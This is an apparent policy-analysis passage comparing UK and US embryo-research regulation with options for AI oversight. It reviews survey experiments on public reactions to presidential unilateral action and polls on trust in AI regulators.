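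The detailed wording of the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 failed once, because it defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the Act. Parliament banned implanting them in women less than three weeks later, and higher courts later overturned the ruling. The authority that the Act created has lasted. Parliament kept it, along with the 14-day limit on embryo research, when it revised the Act in 2008. Ministers announced a plan to abolish the authority in 2010 but later gave up the idea.

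### Embryo research and American presidents

US federal rules on embryo research have mostly concerned public money and have left private laboratories free. In 1979 a government ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on such research, and researchers needed the board's approval to get federal funds for IVF studies. Officials then moved the board's budget to a new commission, expecting its duties to move too, but Congress never transferred them. According to Spivak and colleagues, the rule still required an approval that nobody could give, so the government funded no such research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Neither branch had voted for a ban. An AI law that required an agency's approval before a model's release would have the same weakness if the agency lost its budget or its quorum.

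Every year since 1996, Congress has included the Dickey amendment in the budget, which bars federal money for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. In 1998 scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into almost any type of cell. The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding* recounts that a lawyer at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) concluded that these cells were not embryos. On this reading, the government could pay for work on the cells if someone else had paid to obtain them. Presidents have decided which cells qualify for this funding.

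In August 2001 George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to 21 existing cell lines. Scientists who also wanted to study newer lines often had to build duplicate laboratories with private money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Congress twice passed bills to loosen the limits, and Scientific American reports that Bush vetoed both. Barack Obama reversed the policy in March 2009, and by January 2013 researchers could use federal money to study 200 lines. Supporters tried in two successive Congresses to write Obama's policy into law, so that no later president could undo it, but failed.

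Obama's policy on embryonic stem cells survived Trump's first term. On 23 January 2026, almost 17 years after Obama's order, NIH (2026) stopped accepting new cell lines and asked for comments on relying less on embryonic cells. Scientists may still use the lines NIH had already approved, according to HHS's *NIH Proposes Embryonic Stem Cell Research Shift to Put Patients First* (2026).

Presidents have changed the rules on fetal tissue more often. Trump restricted funding in June 2019, and Biden lifted the restrictions in 2021. In January 2026 the Trump administration ended funding for all research with tissue from abortions, according to The Independent's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*. HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) reports that NIH's spending on such work had already fallen from $115 million in 2018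 to $53 million in 2024. NIH's director cited the decline as one reason for ending the funding, but a critic told Scientific American that the earlier restrictions had caused it. If so, Biden's reversal made funding available again but did not convince scientists that it would last.

Congress's rules have lasted longer than the presidents' policies, but they have not been more carefully considered. In December 2015 it used another budget clause to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to alter the genes that an embryo would pass on. Spivak and colleagues complain that this cut short a national discussion that had included an international summit that month. The clause also halted the agency's work on a technique that replaces faulty DNA in the mother's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. British MPs had debated and approved the technique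 that February, by 382 votes to 128. The British authority then licensed it case by case, and by July 2025 doctors had reported the births of eight children.

Abortion explains some of the contrast, because it divides American parties far more than British ones and would probably have made any American arrangement less stable. The legislative procedures also differed. Parliament could approve one technique under an existing Act, with a licensing body ready to supervise it, whereas opponents of the research in Congress needed only to keep a sentence in the budget.

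Britain's slow route to regulating embryo research would be riskier for AI. IVF spread from one hospital over years, whereas ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months. British embryo researchers also had a strong reason to obey the voluntary authority, because the Commons had just voted for a ban. Britain's AI institute relies on consent with no similar threat of a ban.

### A danger that nobody can yet measure

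Nuclear and embryo research rules can both rely on simple measurements, such as the weight of uranium or plutonium and the age of an embryo in days. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, nearly every country that specifically permits embryo research has some version of the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab. The number is partly arbitrary, although the embryo starts to form the main axis of the body at about that age. Mary Warnock, whose committee recommended the limit in Britain, later said that part of its appeal was that everyone can count to 14.

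The committee that drafted NIH's first guidelines on recombinant DNA research had no agreed measure of danger, so its members voted on how dangerous each kind of experiment was. Fredrickson describes this as scaling "conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". Some of the votes were wrong, but the rules caused little lasting trouble because a later committee could change them. A government can therefore start to regulate without an agreed measure of danger, as long as it can revise its first guesses.

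Legislators regulating AI have also relied on things they can count, such as training operations or revenue, but these do not measure what a model can do. In British embryo law, Parliament set a numerical limit that anyone could check and left the judgement about each project to a licensing body. An AI statute could likewise fix how long officials may test or block a model, and leave the assessment of its dangers to testers who could revise their scales as they learned. The testers would also need the power to refuse a licence to anyone who withholds information, as the embryo authority has always been able to do.

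## Surveys and experiments on which branch the public accepts

To learn which branch the public accepts, researchers have to find out whom people trust to govern AI, whether they mind a president acting without Congress, and whether their answers depend on the procedure or on which party holds power. For example, a person may trust Congress to regulate AI and still welcome a president's order when Congress does nothing, and another may object to executive orders only when the other party's president signs them. Pollsters have asked often about trust in AI regulators since 2025, but the best evidence on presidents who act alone comes from experiments about issues other than AI.

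### Does acting alone cost a president support?

A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question and compares their answers. Christenson and Kriner used five in nationally representative American surveys for *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017), and they describe some of them in *When it comes to executive actions, Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns* (2016).

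In one experiment, all participants read that President Barack Obama had "aggressively used unilateral executive power", and half also read that he did so because of gridlock in Congress. Christenson and Kriner then asked them whether presidents should in some cases bypass Congress by executive order. Democrats strongly supported the idea and Republicans almost uniformly opposed it, whichever version they had read. Only independents became more favourable when they learned about the gridlock.

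Another experiment tested support for Obama's plan to cap student loan payments. Half the respondents read that he was seeking a law and half that he was acting alone. Support for the plan was 73 per cent in the first group and 71 per cent in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. Republicans liked the plan much less than Democrats did, but neither party's supporters cared how he pursued it.

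In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski described three invented presidential candidates, none with a stated party, to about 1,700 US adults. Candidate Jones would let veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, Davis would cut corporate taxes, and Smith would send troops to Eastern Europe. Some respondents read that the candidates would "work with Congress to pass a bill", others read that they would "act without Congress and use the powers of the presidency", and the rest read nothing about the method.

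| Policy | Support lost by acting alone instead of passing a bill | Approval of how the candidate handled the issue, lost the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana | 12 points | 19 points |
| Corporate tax cuts | 9 points | 12 points |
| Troops to Eastern Europe | 3 points (could be chance) | 6 points |

Respondents did not see candidates who promised to act alone as stronger or more effective. The share who thought the candidate respected the rule of law was 16 to 22 percentage points lower than among people who read nothing about how the candidate would act.

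Candidates who proposed to act by order instead of by law lost the most approval among people who agreed with the policy. On the troops question, the loss was 36 points larger among respondents who strongly wanted more defence spending than among those who strongly opposed it. Opponents of a policy already dislike the candidate, so the use of an order has little effect on their opinion. Reeves and Rogowski add that supporters may want a law because a later president can undo an order. Trump, for example, undid Biden's reporting rule.

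They also used a February 2015 survey of 1,000 adults about nine real decisions by presidents from Lincoln to Obama. People who strongly disapproved of executive orders in general were less likely to approve of almost every decision. The gap was 20 percentage points for freeing the slaves and 54 for research on gun violence. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because respondents answered questions about executive orders immediately before the nine decisions, which may have prompted them to answer consistently.

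### Method or policy

Reeves and Rogowski think Christenson and Kriner did not detect the penalty for acting alone because presidents avoid doing so where it would anger the public. If so, tests based on what presidents actually did would cover mostly the safe cases. This is plausible for student loans, a popular policy that Obama chose to pursue. But the two experiments also gave respondents different information. Respondents could judge the unknown Candidate Davis only by his policy and his method, but they already had opinions of Obama.

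The student loan result is also imprecise. If 500 people had read each version, the 2-point gap would have a margin of error of between 5 and 6 points, so a true penalty of 7 points, about the size of Reeves and Rogowski's smaller effects, would still fit the data.

In *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking* (2024), Goehring and Lowande used a larger and more varied test than earlier studies to see whether the public penalizes presidents for acting by order. In September 2020 they showed 4,350 Americans a description and photograph of either Obama or Trump dealing with one of 15 policies. The president took a position, worked with Congress on a bill, or signed an order. They found no penalty for signing an order, and doing so raised the share who said they would vote for Trump, then the incumbent, by 3 percentage points.

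About half the respondents returned for a second survey nine days later and learned whether the promised change had happened. Approval of the president's handling of the policy was 6 points lower among those who learned that the change had failed than among those who learned that it had succeeded. Approval after success was no higher than after the original announcement, so respondents seem to have credited the president for signing as if the change had already happened.

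Goehring and Lowande doubt that this penalty restrains presidents much in practice because few people hear whether an order worked, a point Lowande also makes in *False Front*. The testing framework of August 2026 is an extreme case because it is unpublished, so voters cannot see whether it fails.

Reeves and Rogowski still argue, in their 2022 book *No Blank Check*, that Americans judge presidents by how they use power as well as by what they achieve. Together, the experiments suggest that people do object to the way a president uses power, but that their views of a familiar president's party can easily hide this objection.

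So far, the alternative to an executive order on frontier AI has been no federal rule at all. Reeves and Rogowski's *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict* (2022) tested this kind of choice on three policies. Respondents rated presidents lower for acting alone than for leaving things as they were, even when they shared the president's policy views. The same researchers had found earlier that people accept unilateral action more readily when Congress will not act. Gridlock may therefore reduce the drop in ratings without eliminating it.

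Other politicians can also make the public care about the method. In five more experiments, *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner, 2017) showed that objections from Congress reduce support for executive action across a range of policies, whether the objections concern the constitution or the policy itself. From January 2027, Trump will face a Congress with more reason to object. A British prime minister usually hears fewer objections from the Commons majority, so the public may get less prompting to question similar action by ministers.

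### Whom Americans trust with AI

Few polls let people choose between the president and Congress. A December 2025 Fox News poll did, and found that 28 per cent of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and only 11 per cent the president.

Some of the gap may reflect opinions of Trump more than of the presidency. In the same month, Quinnipiac University's *Voters Give Democrats in Congress a Record Low Job Approval* (2025) reported that most voters thought his use of presidential power went too far. Approval of congressional Democrats' work was also low, at 18 per cent.

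By October 2026 voters were almost equally unhappy with how the two branches were treating AI risks. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,506 adults, reported in Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 57 per cent of the 3,526 registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 54 per cent said the same of Congress. This result does not contradict the Fox poll, because a person can think Congress has neglected AI and still want it to make the rules.

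People tend to prefer a regulator outside elected government when pollsters offer one. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people in October to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48 per cent, followed by a new federal agency "similar to the Food and Drug Administration" with 33 per cent. AI companies and an international organisation had 21 per cent each, and 17 per cent of people trusted none of the choices.

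A new federal agency of this kind would belong to the executive, and the president could dismiss its head. But Congress would normally have to create it, so support for the agency is partly support for both branches. Support for independent experts is just as hard to assign to one branch, because someone must appoint them and decide whether their findings are binding. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Only 54 per cent wanted the US government to make the rules, about the same as the 53 per cent who wanted companies to write them together. People could choose more than one answer about the rules, so many may want both the government and companies to make them.

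Other survey questions don't distinguish between the branches of government. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an AI Policy Institute poll, taken around the time of Trump's June 2026 order, in which 68 per cent wanted the government to require a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release. Either a review required by statute or one run by the White House would fit that description.

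The choice of answers can also inflate support. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked 750 Republican voters how "the federal government should approach risky AI systems". Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, and 41 per cent said the government must approve systems before release. The only other answer was "neither", so no option described the view of a voter who wanted voluntary testing. The 91 per cent total shows that Republicans do not reject government review outright, but it is a poor estimate of how many would support a licensing law.

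### Party and the Anthropic dispute

Partisan differences over AI rules are fairly small unless a question mentions a president or his officials. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans backed the review process. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump on eight policies, and AI regulation was among the policies that divided the parties less. Reeves and Rogowski found that objections to method were largest among people who liked the policy, so a dispute over method could matter more for AI testing than for immigration or abortion. Nobody seems to have tested this.

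Opinion on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic quickly split by party. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, reports a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before the designation. Overall, 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 35 per cent supported it. Republicans supported it by 54 per cent to 29, while Democrats opposed it by 57 to 28. The parties' positions were reversed in Christenson and Kriner's experiments under Obama, when Republicans opposed unilateral power and Democrats defended it.

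Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 47 per cent of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31 per cent with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Democrats chose Anthropic by 78 per cent to 4, and Republicans chose Hegseth by 62 to 14. The survey described Anthropic's rules as meant "to prevent misuse", which may have helped the company a little. The question asked people to choose between a company and an official, but those who answered "something else" often called for Congress to set the rules.

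Not all these answers were firm. In the ITIF survey, 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and a fifth were unsure about emergency laws. Majorities in both parties, 74 per cent of Democrats and 71 per cent of Republicans, agreed that monitoring Americans with AI without a warrant violated the constitution. The statement named a familiar constitutional right, which makes agreement easier, but the result suggests that people can care about a judge's approval even when they disagree about the officials who must obtain it.

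### The November 2026 exit polls

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring describe the combined 56 per cent as covering AI and data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted Republican.

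These answers give Congress a clearer mandate on data centres than on frontier models. Voters could have called the issue crucial because they worried about electricity bills or because they worried about losing control of AI. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which gave governments specific instructions on construction but did not cover model testing.

Voters did not clearly prefer the Democrats on AI either. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published a month before the election, reported that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Navigator's October poll, 21 per cent put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress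 should focus on, up from 7 per cent in December 2025, while 61 per cent chose inflation.

### Parliamentary countries

British surveys show strong support for powers that Parliament has not yet granted. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of about 3,500 people in March 2025, in which 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The question grouped ministers with regulators and did not mention Parliament, so the result does not show whether people would accept a minister's order that MPs had not approved.

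International polling does not suggest that parliamentary systems earn more trust. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share who did ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece, both of which have parliamentary systems, and was 44 per cent in the United States. Respondents may have been thinking of ministers, courts, regulators or their country's general competence.

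A question about "the executive or the legislature" would also puzzle many British respondents, since ministers sit in Parliament. A survey could more usefully ask whether ministers should be able to restrict an AI model by regulation before Parliament votes, and for how long.

### From approval to legitimacy

Public approval is only loosely related to legitimacy, if legitimacy means having a mandate, giving reasons openly and allowing appeals. Someone could have been glad that Commerce took Fable 5 offline and still think Anthropic deserved an explanation. Someone else could dislike a tough AI law but accept it because their representatives had voted on it after a public debate. A poll question about support alone would count the first person as a supporter and the second as an opponent.

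An experiment could separate these judgments. Everyone would read about the same 30-day block on an AI model, but the descriptions would differ in whether the president ordered it or Congress required it by law, which party the president belonged to, whether officials published their reasons and whether the company could appeal. Half the respondents would see each version of each feature. Researchers would need about 2,200 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point effect, about the size of the failure penalty in Goehring and Lowande's study. Testing whether published reasons matter 6 points more to the president's opponents than to supporters would take about four times as many people, far more than most AI polls have had. The researchers could also ask whether people would accept the decision if they disagreed with it, which is closer to measuring legitimacy than asking whether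 they like it.
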